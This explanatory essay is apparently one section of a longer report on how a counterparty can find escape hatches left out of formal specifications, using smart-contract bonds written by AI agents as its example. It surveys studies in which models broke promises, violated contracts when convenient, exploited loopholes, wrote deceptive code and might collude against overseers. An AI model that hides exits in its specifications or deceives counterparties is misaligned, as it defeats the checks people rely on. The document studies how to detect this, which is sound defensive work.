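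An agent that plans to break an announcement isn't always trying to exploit others. In a game where diners split the bill equally, the Llama models repeatedly announced that they would order the expensive meal and then ordered the cheap one, which left everybody better off. Some models also learned to keep their announcements. Claude broke all of its announcements in the first round of that game but only 6 percent in the second.

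In both experiments, everybody knew the promises were not binding. A model that breaks such a promise shows that it doesn't treat its word as a constraint, but it hasn't persuaded anyone that it *could not* break it. Contracts come closer to a feigned binding commitment. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) found that models negotiated contracts and then violated them when convenient. Forbidding violations in the instructions, or giving the models incentives through repeated play, made them more reliable but often greatly reduced the value they got from the deal. The models also failed to write in contingencies, which an honest agent would use to declare an exit.

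Wyse and colleagues had pairs of models cross a board on which each needed coloured chips that the other held. In one version, the two could negotiate a contract that software enforced, listing the squares for which one player would give the other a chip. If that player had run out of the right chips, its whole score fell to zero. The researchers found that enforced contracts the models negotiated themselves could produce better joint results than ordinary trading. But the software enforced only the listed squares, so a player that left one out did not have to give a chip for it.

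Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner asked models to read 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and predict whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model was right 88 percent of the time, and 84 percent after the researchers replaced every name in the code with a random string. Both figures are far higher than the one-third detection rate in the worked example, but these programs weren't written to fool a reader.

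The researchers then had agents write programs to play against each other, and each agent could read its opponent's previous program. They told some agents to cooperate, some to maximise their score, and some to deceive where it helped. Only the last group often wrote feints, code that seemed designed mainly to mislead the opponent, but these agents did not do much better than their opponents. Agents told only to maximise their score did look for weaknesses in the other side's code, which is a reason to expect some of them to find a gap in a specification without being told to deceive. *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (2025) similarly reports that models with a goal that conflicted with a user's ambiguous request could choose the reading that served their own goal.

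An agent should find it harder to feign a commitment when the other side can see more of its program. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* extends the theory to programs that get only partial information about each other. Each program receives a list of programs its opponent might be, with a probability for each, instead of the opponent's code. In experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, more information led to more cooperation. The bond's specification gives the counterparty similar partial information. It narrows the possibilities to programs in which "withdraw" fails before day 30, and those programs may or may not include "migrate".

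The concern in the study is that AI systems might cooperate with each other against their human overseers. An overseer would therefore welcome a gap that keeps two such systems from trusting each other.

None of these studies asked a model to write a formal specification for code that it could later profit from escaping. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner say they left out formal verification. The experiments show that models break non-binding promises, violate contracts when it suits them and write misleading code when told to. Whether a model would omit an escape hatch from a specification without being told to remains untested.

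## How can a counterparty find what a specification leaves out?

A counterparty can search a specification for a missing release condition without knowing why the agent left it out. It needs the specification, preferably the code too, and a prover it can run itself. The simplest checks show only that a proof tests something. Stronger checks make the prover report the function "migrate" even if the counterparty doesn't know it exists.

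### Does the proof test anything?

Vacuity checking began in hardware verification. Beer and colleagues at IBM's research laboratory in Haifa reported in 1997 that about 20 percent of specifications typically passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new design. Each vacuous pass pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the model of the design's environment. The engineers were checking their own work, so the figure gives some idea of how often honest first attempts go wrong.

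The basic test is to ask the prover to prove "false" at the end of the rule. If it succeeds, no case ever got that far. How well this works can depend on how the author wrote the rule. The bond whose release day is a placeholder of 0 could have either of these:

```
version 1:   assume  day < releaseDay()
             check   B′ ≥ B

version 2:   check   day < releaseDay()  ⇒  B′ ≥ B
```

B and B′ are again the bond's tokens before and after a call. Both versions pass for any code. In version 1, no day satisfies the assumption, so no case reaches the check and the vacuity test raises a warning. In version 2, every case reaches the check, so the vacuity test raises no warning, and every case passes because the left side of the implication is always false. Certora has separate tests for conclusions that are always true and for implications whose left side never holds, but they run only in its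 "advanced" mode. None of these tests, including the vacuity test, runs by default. Certora suggests starting with the basic mode because the advanced one also flags some correct rules. A counterparty has more reason to fear a missed fault than a false alarm, so it should still ask for the advanced mode.

The Move Prover has similar options. CertiK got a warning for the coin's set-up function only when it turned on two of them together, one that looks for contradictory assumptions and one that treats a function that always fails as a contradiction. CertiK now uses both routinely but warns that they miss some contradictions.

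*IronSpec* (Goldweber, Yu and colleagues, 2024) presents a set of tools for testing specifications written in Dafny. It traces a bug at the lending protocol Notional to a partly vacuous specification, which suggests that a vacuity test could have exposed the bug. The simplest tool reads the postconditions without calling a prover. It raises an alarm if they ignore all the inputs or leave all the outputs unconstrained, and a milder warning if they leave only some outputs unconstrained. On six verified open-source systems, this tool helped find five specification bugs. One was in an Amazon encryption library, whose specification would have accepted an "encrypt" function that returned a zero byte for every message.

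A tool like this could flag "setPayout", whose postcondition doesn't constrain the release day, if it counted stored variables as outputs. But no vacuity test finds "migrate" in the original bond, because the property that "withdraw" fails before day 30 is not trivially true, and the prover checks it.

### Damaging the code on purpose

*Mutation testing*, which Fern used to find behaviour that a chip's tests never checked, also works on proofs. The tester makes a changed copy of the code, called a *mutant*, and runs the proof again. If the proof fails, the specification has caught the change. If the proof still succeeds, the specification may not constrain the behaviour that changed.

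Removing the date check from "withdraw" breaks the original bond's proof, as it should. Deleting the line in "migrate" that restricts it to the agent lets any stranger take the 100 tokens, but the proof still succeeds. It also succeeds after any other change to "migrate", so the counterparty knows to inspect that function.

The next table applies the method to other versions of the bond.

| Weak point in the specification | Deliberate damage | Does the proof still succeed? |
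|---|---|---|
| It ignores what happens during a pause | Let anybody withdraw during a pause | Yes |
| "Locked" means only that a status field reads "LOCKED" | Let anybody call "migrate" | Yes |
| "Claim" never has to pay | Make "claim" always fail | Yes |
| The author assumed what "custody" does | Make "custody" give the tokens away | Yes |
| Each call may spend 1 token | Spend 2 tokens | No |
| The arbiter is assumed to be honest | Let anybody call "release" | No |

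Mutation testing misses the spending allowance because the rule tightly constrains each call, but the loss comes from many calls. It misses the arbiter because the specification does prohibit strangers from releasing the tokens.

Fonseca and colleagues built a mutation tool after they found that IronFleet's specification did not require protection against executing a request twice. The tool altered conditions, blocked updates and removed statements at random. On the three functions they tested, it took an average of 377, 18 and 8,015 attempts to disable the protection without breaking the proof. Random search can be slow because a change passes only if it matches in both IronFleet's protocol layer and its implementation layer. The team also knew which functions to try, which a counterparty might not.

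CertiK's auditors work more deliberately. They consider what a specification should rule out, add exactly that to the code, and check that verification fails in the expected way. For the bond, the counterparty could add a function that sends everything to the agent. This test is useful even if the deployed code has no escape hatch, because changing existing lines might never reveal that the specification would allow one.

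Sorting through the surviving mutants takes the most work, because a change may not affect a program's behaviour. *MutDafny* (Amaral, Mendes and Campos, 2025) generated 118,458 mutants from 794 verified Dafny programs, and the specifications caught 82 percent on average. One person then spent eight hours examining 284 survivors from 24 files by hand. Of these, 157 behaved like the original program, 77 pointed to weaknesses in five specifications, and 50 remained unclear.

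Silva and colleagues automate much of this sorting. Their tool runs the original and each surviving mutant on up to 200 valid inputs, and keeps a mutant only if some input gives a different output. They certified 3,323 of 3,910 methods as weakly specified. That share is inflated, because one of their two sources includes a deliberately weak specification, written by a language model, for every problem. The other source is more informative because people had labelled its 218 specifications by hand. Of those they had judged strong, 19 turned out to be weak.

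Mutation testing also shows which properties catch the most mutants. In experiments on token contracts, *Automated Invariant Generation for Solidity Smart Contracts* (2024) found that properties outside the official token standard accounted for more than 96 percent of the mutants caught. A counterparty should therefore be wary of a proof that covers only properties from the standard.

Checking a mutant against every rule can take hours, even if one of them catches it. *User Experience with Language-Independent Formal Verification* (2019) describes a multi-signature wallet from which the testers removed the check that all signatures come from different people. Of seven rules, five failed, one still passed, and one ran for three hours without a result. One failure is enough to catch a mutant, but running all seven rules one after another would have taken more than six hours.

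### Testing the specification without the code

A counterparty with only the specification can write down a concrete event and use the prover to check whether the specification forbids it. Fonseca's team did this with its proof about IronFleet's counter.

Goldweber and colleagues turned the idea into a method. In one of their examples, a specification for sorting requires only that the output be in ascending order. The tester tries to prove that this specification rejects 42, 500 as the sorted version of 42, 1, 500. The proof fails, which could mean that the specification is wrong or that the prover needs a hint. The tester then tries to prove that the specification accepts the answer. This proof succeeds, so the specification is wrong.

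For the bond, the counterparty might try these:

```
should be forbidden:   day 5, 100 tokens before a call and 0 after it
should be forbidden:   day 5, 100 tokens, then 99, then 98
should be forbidden:   day 22, no delivery, the counterparty claims and gets 0
should be covered:     day 5, the contract is paused
```

The first test exposes the gap in the original specification, and the second exposes the spending allowance, which mutation testing missed. The third catches a "claim" function that never has to pay. The last checks the preconditions and fails if they exclude pauses. For each test, the counterparty has to think of the event but doesn't need to know how the tokens might leave.

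Using this method and its other tools, the team found ten specification bugs in the six verified systems. Three were in QBFT, a protocol with which computers agree on the next block even if some of them cheat. Its specification described what a cheating computer can do. One error stopped the cheating computer from forwarding certain signatures it had received, and another let it use honest computers' signatures that it had never received. The safety proof passed because the errors offset each other. When the team corrected only the first, the proof failed, and the team could construct a history in which the protocol violated its safety property. Anyone who reads a proof should test its description of the attacker as well as the property.

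Goldweber's team also uses mutation in the other direction, making the specification stricter and checking whether the unchanged code still satisfies it. If it does, the original specification requires less than the code does. The experiments produced 61 such mutations, 13 of which the team considered false alarms. In a verified file server, the surviving mutations showed that the specification would accept a version that always answered certain requests with an error.

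This technique suits honest authors better than a suspicious counterparty because it finds gaps that the code does not use. If the bond contains "migrate", the proof fails under a stricter specification that forbids early transfers, so the tool discards that specification and does not report the gap. The tool would report the gap if "migrate" were deleted, but the bond would then be safe. Goldweber and colleagues acknowledge this limit for cases where the specification and the code share a fault.

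### Listing every way out

The counterparty can avoid having to imagine each exit by requiring a complete list of release conditions. The bond may lose tokens *only if* a condition on the list holds:

```
for every function f, every caller, every argument:
    B′ < B   ⇒   day ≥ 30
```

This is the no-exit rule rearranged into a logically equivalent form, which makes it easier to see what the agent has reserved for itself. Every way of releasing the tokens must appear on the right of the arrow, and the rule forbids any that does not.

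To check the rule, the counterparty can use a pattern that RareSkills describes for Certora's prover:

```
choose any caller, any day, any function f, any arguments
before = the bond's balance, read from the token contract
call f
after  = the bond's balance, read from the token contract
check:   after < before  ⇒  day ≥ 30
```

As with the no-exit rule, "withdraw" passes and "migrate" does not. To break the last line with "migrate", the solver needs the agent as caller, a destination other than the bond itself, a positive balance, and any day before 30. It can satisfy all of these at once, so the report would look something like this:

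```
withdraw    verified
migrate     VIOLATED
              caller = agent      destination = a second account
              day    = 5          before = 100      after = 0
              "after < before" is true, "day ≥ 30" is false
```

The rule does not mention "migrate", and its author could have written it without knowing that the function exists. The check of MakerDAO's equation also did not refer to any specific function, and it failed on "init", which people had overlooked for years.

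The agent can now delete "migrate", make it fail before day 30, or add "or the agent calls migrate" to the list. The proof succeeds with any of these changes. If the agent chooses the third, the counterparty can see that the tokens stay locked only until day 30 or until the agent calls "migrate", which it can do at any time. The counterparty can then decline.

Most useful bonds have more than one release condition, and a condition may itself conceal an exit. Suppose the agent may also have its tokens back once the counterparty has accepted the work, which the contract records in a variable called "accepted". A rule that lists "accepted" is of little use if the agent can set that variable. So the counterparty has to ask what can change each condition, and then what can change the answer:

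```
B′ < B                         ⇒   day ≥ 30  or  accepted
accepted′  and  not accepted   ⇒   caller = counterparty
always:                            counterparty′ = counterparty
always:                            logic′ = logic
```

The third line stops anyone from changing the address that the contract treats as the counterparty's. The fourth line stops anyone from replacing the code. The list is complete when every condition depends only on the date or on an act by someone the counterparty has agreed to trust. The prover also has to check that the contract starts with the right address and with "accepted" set to false.

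Each of these rules is about a single call, but together they cover any sequence of calls. Suppose some of the tokens are gone by day 12. Some call was the first to lower the balance, and the first line guarantees that "accepted" was true at that moment. It was false at the start, so an earlier call set it to true, and the second line guarantees that the counterparty made that call. The third and fourth lines ensure that it really was the counterparty and that the verified code was running. If the bond can hand control to another contract in the middle of a call, as the "lend" function did, the rules must hold at that moment too.

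One set of preconditions may not suit every function, so RareSkills suggests giving different functions different conditions inside the rule. This is often necessary, but a special condition for "migrate" could bring the omission back. A counterparty should look for any line in a rule that treats one function differently.

An "only if" rule does not protect the counterparty's right to be paid, since a bond that never pays anybody satisfies it. The rule also does not help if the author assumed what "custody" does instead of proving it. It will miss tokens that leave through the token's own contract unless the prover also checks that contract's functions.

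### Comparing two runs

Another approach is to list who may influence the outcome, and check that nobody else can. Imagine two histories in which the dates and all the counterparty's calls are the same, while the agent may act differently. The bond should then hold the same number of tokens on every day before day 30:

same dates and same counterparty calls ⇒ B₁(d) = B₂(d) for every day d < 30

Here B₁(d) and B₂(d) are the balances on day d in the two histories. If the agent does nothing in the first history and calls "migrate" on day 5 in the second, the balances are 100 and 0, so the property fails.

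Security researchers call this kind of property *non-interference*. A violation is a difference between two traces, so the property can't be written as a set of allowed traces, like the sets S and P used earlier. An ordinary prover can check it if the rule runs two copies of the contract side by side. Fern's search for hardware Trojans worked on the same principle, comparing a circuit's outputs for two values of an undefined signal.

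The comparison also catches the blocked claim, which the "only if" rule misses. If two histories differ only in whether the agent has flipped its switch, and in both the counterparty calls "claim" on day 22 after a missed delivery, the bond pays 100 tokens in one and nothing in the other. The agent has therefore influenced a payout it was not supposed to affect.

To show that a specification is strong, Silva and colleagues have Dafny call a method twice with the same input and try to prove that the outputs match. Dafny reasons about each call using only the method's specification, so a successful proof covers every program that the specification allows. The proof succeeded for 587 of the 3,910 methods, though 72 of these needed more than the automatic tool. In one, Dafny needed help to conclude that two lists are equal if they have the same length and the same element in every position.

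The same check works on the bond's specification without its code. It would fail for the original bond, because the specification doesn't restrict the balance after a call to anything other than "withdraw".

A two-run check cannot find a fault that appears in both runs. Suppose the contract sent the tokens back to the agent the first time the counterparty called it after day 10. The counterparty's calls are the same in both runs, so the balances would match and the property would hold. The check also allows any influence that passes through a permitted input. If the oracle's report is permitted and the agent controls the oracle, the agent can still release itself. Silva's team excludes programs that make random choices, since two runs of such a program can differ even when nothing is wrong.

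### A specification that the agent did not write

In every check so far, the counterparty examines or corrects a specification the agent supplied. The counterparty can also write its own specification from the promise, ideally before it sees the code, and ask the agent to prove that the code meets it. An agent that wants to keep "migrate" then has to satisfy a property it did not choose.

The counterparty does not need to be an expert on the contract. Goldweber's team found bugs in systems it had not built, and finding the one in the file server took one to two hours. Fonseca's team recommends that people who did not write a specification should write the tests for it, and that projects should reuse those tests. For common promises such as "locked until day 30", a trusted third party could maintain one specification for everybody. Bernardi and colleagues likewise suggested reusing smart-contract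 specifications once they are known to be correct.

A second author helps only if they do not share the first author's mistakes. *Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?* (Dubray, 2026) reports an audit of the payment software in Dubray's own restaurant. Claude models both wrote and audited the code, and the audit used a formal model of the payment process and a simulator of the card-payment company. It found seven gaps in how the software handled failures. But it could not find a mistake about the format of the company's replies, because the simulator contained the same mistake. A single query to the company's real test system revealed the mistake, which meant that one of the software's recovery procedures could never have run.

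Two authors can also misunderstand each other about what a specification is for. *Not All Specifications Are Created Equal* (2024), a report on introducing verification to a team of smart-contract developers, found that experienced engineers held three views of this. It warns that mixing these views without coordination leaves the assurance fragmented. If the agent's engineers describe what each function does and the counterparty expects a statement about the whole contract, each side may believe the other has covered the gap.

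A counterparty still needs the other checks even when outsiders wrote the specification. Notional submitted its code to Certora, an outside firm, for formal verification, but the check meant to catch the dangerous flaw was badly constructed.

### Enforcing the rule while the contract runs

The contract itself can also check a property each time somebody uses it. Noda, in *From 'Code Is Law' to 'Spec Is Law'*, describes a proposal by the investment firm a16z crypto to prove properties of a whole system before launch and then have every transaction tested against them. A transaction that would break a property fails, and the blockchain undoes its effects. For the bond, the guard would wrap every function:

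```
before = tokens held by the bond
run the function
if day < 30 and tokens held by the bond < before, undo everything
```

On day 5, "migrate" would send the tokens away, the guard would detect the transfer, and the tokens would be returned before the transaction ended. Unlike a proof, the guard uses the actual values and arithmetic. It is also only three lines long, so the counterparty can read it. If the bond allows claims, the guard needs an exception for them under the agreed conditions.

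The guard has to cover every function. Euler had a solvency check that most of its functions called, and the attacker used a function that didn't. A prover can confirm that no function bypasses the guard, which is usually easier than proving the property itself. Noda mentions that the XRP Ledger, a blockchain, builds such checks into the underlying system, so contract authors can't leave them out.

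Even a complete guard runs only when somebody calls the bond. It does not run if the token's issuer reassigns the 100 tokens in the token's own contract. If the agent can replace the bond's code, it can replace the guard too.

A badly chosen guard can hurt honest parties. Suppose the guard required a balance of 100 tokens at the end of every call, instead of comparing the balance before and after. If the issuer deducted a fee of 1 token, every guarded call before day 30 would fail, including the agent's call to record its delivery. The counterparty could then claim the bond even though the agent had done the work.

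A formal specification would have caught Balancer's rounding error only if it protected the value of a share, though Noda, whose company sells blockchain infrastructure, writes that one would have caught it "by definition". The rules that Certora had proved for Balancer held throughout the theft, so enforcing them at run time would not have prevented it. Run-time checks also make every transaction more expensive, and a check inside one protocol doesn't cover how several protocols interact.

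### What the checks cost

The strongest checks are the hardest to finish. According to Trail of Bits, solvers often time out because of heavy nonlinear arithmetic (such as multiplying two unknown numbers) or many changes to stored data. A time-out neither proves nor disproves the property. Certora recommends running its simplest built-in check first, because a function that times out there will almost certainly time out on interesting properties.

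The agent writes the code, so it can make the counterparty's rule hard to prove, deliberately or not, and then offer a proof of an easier rule. A counterparty should treat a prover time-out on the main rule as a refusal. This policy is reasonable for a bond, which can be a few lines long, but it would exclude many complex contracts whose owners are honest.

Authors often get a difficult proof to finish by replacing a function with a simpler description, which can hide an exit if it leaves out something the function can do. Suppose the bond pays the agent interest, and the calculation is too hard for the solver. If the author tells the prover that interest is always 0, the proof may pass while the real function pays out all 100 tokens as interest. If the author allows interest to be any amount, the description can't hide a real exit, but the prover may reject a sound contract because of an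 interest payment of 100 that the real function would never make. CertiK faced this choice with the coin's address and let the prover assume any address. The author can narrow the description to "between 0 and 1 token", but then somebody has to prove that the real function stays within those limits.

A strict rule also rejects code from honest agents. An agent that included "migrate" only for repairs fails the "only if" check, just as one that planned to misuse it would. It can fix this by declaring the function and giving the counterparty time to object. Warnings from mutation testing take more work to interpret, because most of those that Amaral's team examined were harmless. Rejecting every contract with a surviving mutant would turn away many sound ones.

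Goldweber's team needed between a few hours and several days to write a full set of tests for one system, and its longest automatic run took about three hours on a cluster of 21 servers. That is too much work for one small bond, but many bonds could share a tested specification, which favours standard promises over ones written for a single deal.

Some promises can't be formalised as they stand. If the agent promises to "keep enough in the bond to cover reasonable claims", no formula captures "reasonable". The parties can agree on a precise part, such as a minimum of 80 tokens until day 30, and name an arbiter to decide when to release the other 20. The arbiter's decision becomes a listed release condition. The prover can prove that only the arbiter can release those 20 tokens, and that nobody can release the 80 before day 30. It can't prove that the arbiter will be reasonable, so the counterparty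 should count only the 80 tokens as locked.

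## How well do AI models write and audit specifications?

Testing a specification by hand is too much work for one small bond. An AI model might do it for a few dollars, either by writing the counterparty's own specification from the agent's promise or by searching the agent's specification for omissions. Researchers measured both abilities in 2026, and their results also indicate how often an author omits something by accident.

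### Turning a description into a specification

Agarwal and colleagues took 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. Each problem describes in words the input a program will receive and the output it must produce. The models had to write the precondition and postcondition in Verus, but not the program.

The team tested each specification on concrete cases for which they knew the correct verdict. In one example, a program must find the first position of a number in a sorted list, and its specification can go wrong in four ways.

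| Mistake | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition too narrow | Requires all the numbers to differ, which excludes the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 | A wrong program can pass |
| Precondition too broad | Doesn't require the list to be sorted | A right program can fail |
| Postcondition too loose | Accepts any position of 20 | A wrong program can pass |
| Postcondition too strict | Never accepts the answer "not in the list" | A right program can fail |

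Many of the test cases came from contestants. Once a program has passed the official tests on Codeforces, a rival can submit an input meant to break it. If the site rejects the input as invalid, a good precondition should reject it too. If the input is valid and the program answers wrongly, a good postcondition should reject that answer. The average problem had 21 invalid inputs and 55 wrong answers.

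Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a specification that passed every test for 77.8 percent of the problems, compared with 57.8 percent for GPT-5.3 Codex and 51.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Three open-weight models scored between 21.5 and 25.5 percent. These results are from May, and newer models would probably do better.

GPT-5.3 Codex's specifications accepted everything they should for 76.6 percent of the problems, but almost one in five of all its specifications was wrong only because it permitted too much. That share was 8 percent for Opus and 5 percent for Gemini. Some of these specifications may have been too permissive only about invalid inputs, which would not let a wrong program pass.

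The models sometimes left out a task's main requirement. One problem asks for pairs of numbers with no common divisor greater than 1. GPT-5.3 Codex required only that they not both be even, so its specification accepts 3 and 6. In another problem, the program must pick four sticks from a list to form the rectangle with the smallest ratio of squared perimeter to area. With sticks of length 2, 8, 1, 4, 8, 2, 1 and 5, the answer is 1 by 2, with a ratio of 18. GPT-5.3 Codex required a rectangle but not the smallest ratio, so its specification also accepts 1 by 8, with a ratio of 40.5. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, didn't even require the sticks to come from the list.

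The models could often solve problems they had specified incorrectly. Agarwal's team had GPT-5.3 Codex write Python programs for 187 such problems, and it solved 153.

Whether a model writes a correct specification also depends partly on chance. The team ran GPT-5.3 Codex three times on all 581 problems. It wrote a correct specification at least once for 439 of them, but all three times for only 202. For the other 237 of those 439, or two-fifths of all the problems, it got the specification right on some runs and wrong on others, with the same instructions. It also judged its own work unreliably, approving 49 of 191 wrong specifications.

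(The literature uses "sound" and "complete" in opposite senses here. Agarwal and colleagues call a specification that accepts wrong answers unsound, while most of the other work in this section calls it incomplete.)

### Training a model to rule out wrong answers

Huang and colleagues used a similar measure to train models. Their method, SpecRL, runs a finished program on chosen inputs, then replaces each output with a plausible wrong one. The more of these altered input-output pairs a specification rejects, the higher its score.

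In the earlier example, a function should return the largest number in a list. The altered outputs are 14 (the sum), 100 and 3 for the list 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, and 99 for an empty list. A specification that covers only non-empty lists and requires only a result at least as large as every element rejects just the 3. Also requiring the result to be in the list rejects 14 and 100 as well. Half of the reward depends on the share of altered outputs rejected, and the other half is given if the program provably meets the specification. The weaker specification therefore gets 0.625 and the stronger one 0.875.

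Without the reward for verification, the model rejected more wrong outputs (29.4 percent instead of 22.2), but the programs failed to meet its specifications more often than before training. Even with the full reward, the largest trained model rejected only 27.0 percent of the wrong outputs when given eight attempts at each of 232 harder programs, up from 21.4 percent before training. GPT-5.1, a much larger general model, rejected 26.3 percent.

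In one case, the specification supplied with the data was weak. It was for a function that searches a list for an item, and it required that if the function reports the item as found, the item is in the list. A function that always answers "not found" would satisfy it. The bond's property for "claim" had the same fault. The supplied specification rejected only two of eight wrong answers. Rewarding a model for matching or beating the supplied specification produced one that rejected five, after which the reward could not increase further. SpecRL's reward led to a specification that rejected all eight.

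Because the promise does not affect this reward, a model trained on the reward would tend to disclose "migrate" in the bond's specification without treating it as a breach.

### Specifications for real software

*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) uses 500 issues that users reported in real Python projects, rather than short, precisely worded contest problems. Each issue comes with the developers' fix and a set of hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote fixes that passed the tests for 85.0 percent of the issues. Other models then looked for inputs on which these fixes behaved differently from the developers' fix, and only 58.2 percent of the issues had a fix that survived this search.

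The difference is 26.8 percent of all 500 issues, or nearly a third of the fixes that passed the tests, although Ma and colleagues describe it as 26.8 percent of the passing fixes. Some of the overturned fixes may have been reasonable, because a loosely worded issue report can allow more than one fix.

The team also built a formal specification for each issue. To check that a specification was strong enough, they required verification to fail for the original faulty code and for most deliberately damaged copies of the fix. They also had models try to write an incorrect fix that would still pass verification.

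When Claude received one of these formal specifications, the share of issues with a passing fix rose to 95.1 percent on average, and it dropped by only 0.9 points when the fix also had to pass verification. With a specification in structured prose, 97.8 percent passed the tests, but that share fell by 17.8 points after auditing models rejected some of the fixes. The comparison slightly favours the formal specifications because a verifier checks only what the specification covers, whereas the auditors counted any difference from the developers' fix.

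Writing the specification itself did not improve Claude's success rate, which stayed between 83.8 and 85.6 percent. Requiring the fix to verify against Claude's own specification changed the rate by at most 1.6 points, so the proofs screened out almost no fixes, although the audit had found that many such fixes were wrong.

To find out why, the team had Claude write specifications from the issue and the existing code alone, and had three auditing models examine them. Of these specifications, 56 percent passed, 42.5 percent failed because they covered too few functions, and 4 percent failed because a buggy version of a function they covered could still verify. The bond's specification also covers too few functions, since it ignores "migrate".

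Claude wrote better specifications when its fix passed the tests, but half of them still failed the audit. When the fix did not pass, 92 percent failed.

### Asking the person who knows

Lahiri uses *intent formalization* to mean translating what a user wants into checkable specifications, and argues for a research programme on it. The specifications could be a few tests, conditions that a program checks as it runs, or full specifications for a prover. The range ends with special-purpose languages from which a tool generates correct code.

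Lahiri illustrates the problem with a request to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. The user might want 1, 2, 3, 4 or 1, 3, 4. The tool TiCoder generates several candidate programs, finds inputs on which they disagree, and asks the user whether a particular output is right. In a study with 15 professional developers, TiCoder raised the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly from 40 to 84 percent.

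The same approach would suit the bond. A model could draft several formal readings of "the agent cannot take the tokens back before day 30". One might restrict only "withdraw" and another every function. The first would allow the history "lock on day 0, migrate on day 5" and the second would forbid it. The counterparty can say whether that history breaks the promise without reading a formula. But if every draft restricted only "withdraw", the counterparty would never be asked about it.

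### Finding what someone else left out

*When Correctness Feedback Erases Evidence* (Agrawal, 2026) tested whether models can find gaps in specifications. Agrawal took 12 small functions with Verus specifications and weakened each postcondition. Five of the weakened postconditions kept a meaningful requirement, and the other seven did not constrain the output at all. Agrawal then asked four models to write programs that satisfied the weakened specifications but did the wrong thing.

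A program counted only if it verified against the weakened specification, failed against the original one, ran, and gave a wrong answer in a known case. Such a program proves that the weakened specification has a gap, just as the day-5 history proves a gap in the bond's specification.

With three independent attempts, the models succeeded in 85 of 144 trials, or 59.0 percent. When each new attempt came with a report from the compiler, the verifier and the tests on the previous one, they succeeded in only 39 trials, or 27.1 percent. A failed test is normally a reason to correct the program, but here the models needed a wrong program as evidence. The reports apparently led them to correct it, even though their instructions still asked for a wrong program.

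Agrawal checked this by keeping the previous attempts but leaving the reports blank. The rate was 49.3 percent, so the content of the reports accounts for about 70 percent of the gap. The effect did not appear in smaller tests with Dafny and Lean, where feedback did slightly better, so it may be specific to Verus or to these tasks.

The wrong programs helped repair the specifications. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote 48 programs from the weakened specifications of 16 tasks, and 42 verified, but only 14 met the original requirements. After a model used the wrong programs to strengthen the specifications, 39 of 48 met the requirements, compared with 44 with the original specifications.

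The 59 percent figure is probably too optimistic for a counterparty, who wouldn't know whether the specification had a gap. Agrawal told the models that the specification was weakened and showed them examples of wrong programs. The study included no intact specifications, so it can't measure how often a model would raise a false alarm. On the other hand, some failures came from badly formed code. The models succeeded in only 50 of 84 trials where nothing constrained the output, even though a program that always returned the same number could have been enough.

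More attempts help considerably. A single attempt succeeded 26.4 percent of the time. At that rate, at least one of three independent attempts would succeed 60.1 percent of the time, which is close to the observed figure, and at least one of ten would succeed about 95 percent of the time. These estimates assume that every gap is equally easy to find, which isn't true, since the models succeeded in only 2 of 12 trials on one task.

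### Reading the deployed code

A counterparty that has the code can also have a model search it for flaws. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang et al., 2026) collects 541 real attacks on smart contracts and recreates the state of the blockchain at the time of each. The best agents identified the flaw in 37.5 percent of cases, exploited it in 43.7 percent and repaired it in 23.4 percent. The strongest attacker, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5, took $57.4 million in simulated profit from 200 contracts at $2.39 per contract.

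*Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) tested agents on another set of contracts with 120 known flaws. Claude Opus 4.6 found 57 of them, or 47.5 percent. It found at least one flaw in 30 of the 40 tasks. Earlier results on the same benchmark suggest that finding a flaw is harder than repairing it, since GPT-5.2 repaired 90.2 percent of flaws once it knew which mechanism was broken.

These rates would be too low for a counterparty protecting a large contract, but the bond is only a few lines long, and "migrate" is easy to see. The agents in both studies also weren't told what the owner had promised. They could recognise theft by a stranger as a flaw, but an owner using an owner-only function may look normal to a model that hasn't been told about the promise.

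Least Authority, a software auditing company, uses formal tools mainly to find possible violations, which its auditors then trace back to the real code. It limits its claims of assurance because client projects often lack a complete specification and change frequently, and audits last only a few weeks.

### Proofs of the wrong statement

There are documented cases in mathematics of AI systems satisfying a checker through a flawed formal statement. Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems, and volunteers have translated many of them into Lean so that AI systems can try to prove them. In November 2025, Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, solved Problem 124 overnight without human help. Nguyễn (2025) raised the result on a forum for Lean users in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, and the mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that somebody first had to confirm that the formal statement was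 right.

Harmonic's proof was correct, but the problem as Erdős stated it was probably not the one he meant. Alexeev explains in *Formalization of Erdős problems* that Erdős and three colleagues published a conjecture in 1996 that still seems to be open. Shortly before his death, Erdős restated it with different conditions and may not have noticed that the new version had a simple solution.

Alexeev, who set Aristotle to work on the problem, also found that errors in translating problems into formal statements were more common than expected. The formal version of Problem 480 required *m* to be non-zero instead of *n*, and Aristotle found a counterexample that relied on this error. For Problem 56, mathematicians had found a counterexample in 1994 with a parameter of 212. Aristotle found a trivial one with values around 2, because the statement lacked a condition that everyone had taken for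 granted.

Nothing suggests that Aristotle was trying to cheat. A prover looks for any proof of the statement it receives, and a flawed statement often has an easy one. *OEIS Open* (2026) makes this point about its own collection of conjectures and says that some of the statements are probably flawed. It also reports that a human review of 44 conjectures resolved by an earlier AI system found no such errors, so careful preparation can keep them rare.

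Repeated failure to prove a statement is a warning sign that the statement may be wrong, and so is an easy success. In *AI4SLT* (2026), a project that used AI agents to formalise statistical theory, three false statements passed several rounds of checking by the AI. The agent never proved them and kept proposing larger rewrites of the proof. A human eventually showed they were false by constructing counterexamples. The project now recommends rechecking the statement whenever a proof stalls.

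Even when a formal statement and its proof are both correct, they may not show that the user's own argument is correct. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), a user gave ChatGPT a wrong proof of a true statement and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The model returned a valid Lean proof that used a different, correct argument. A reader who saw that Lean had accepted the proof might conclude that the original argument was sound.

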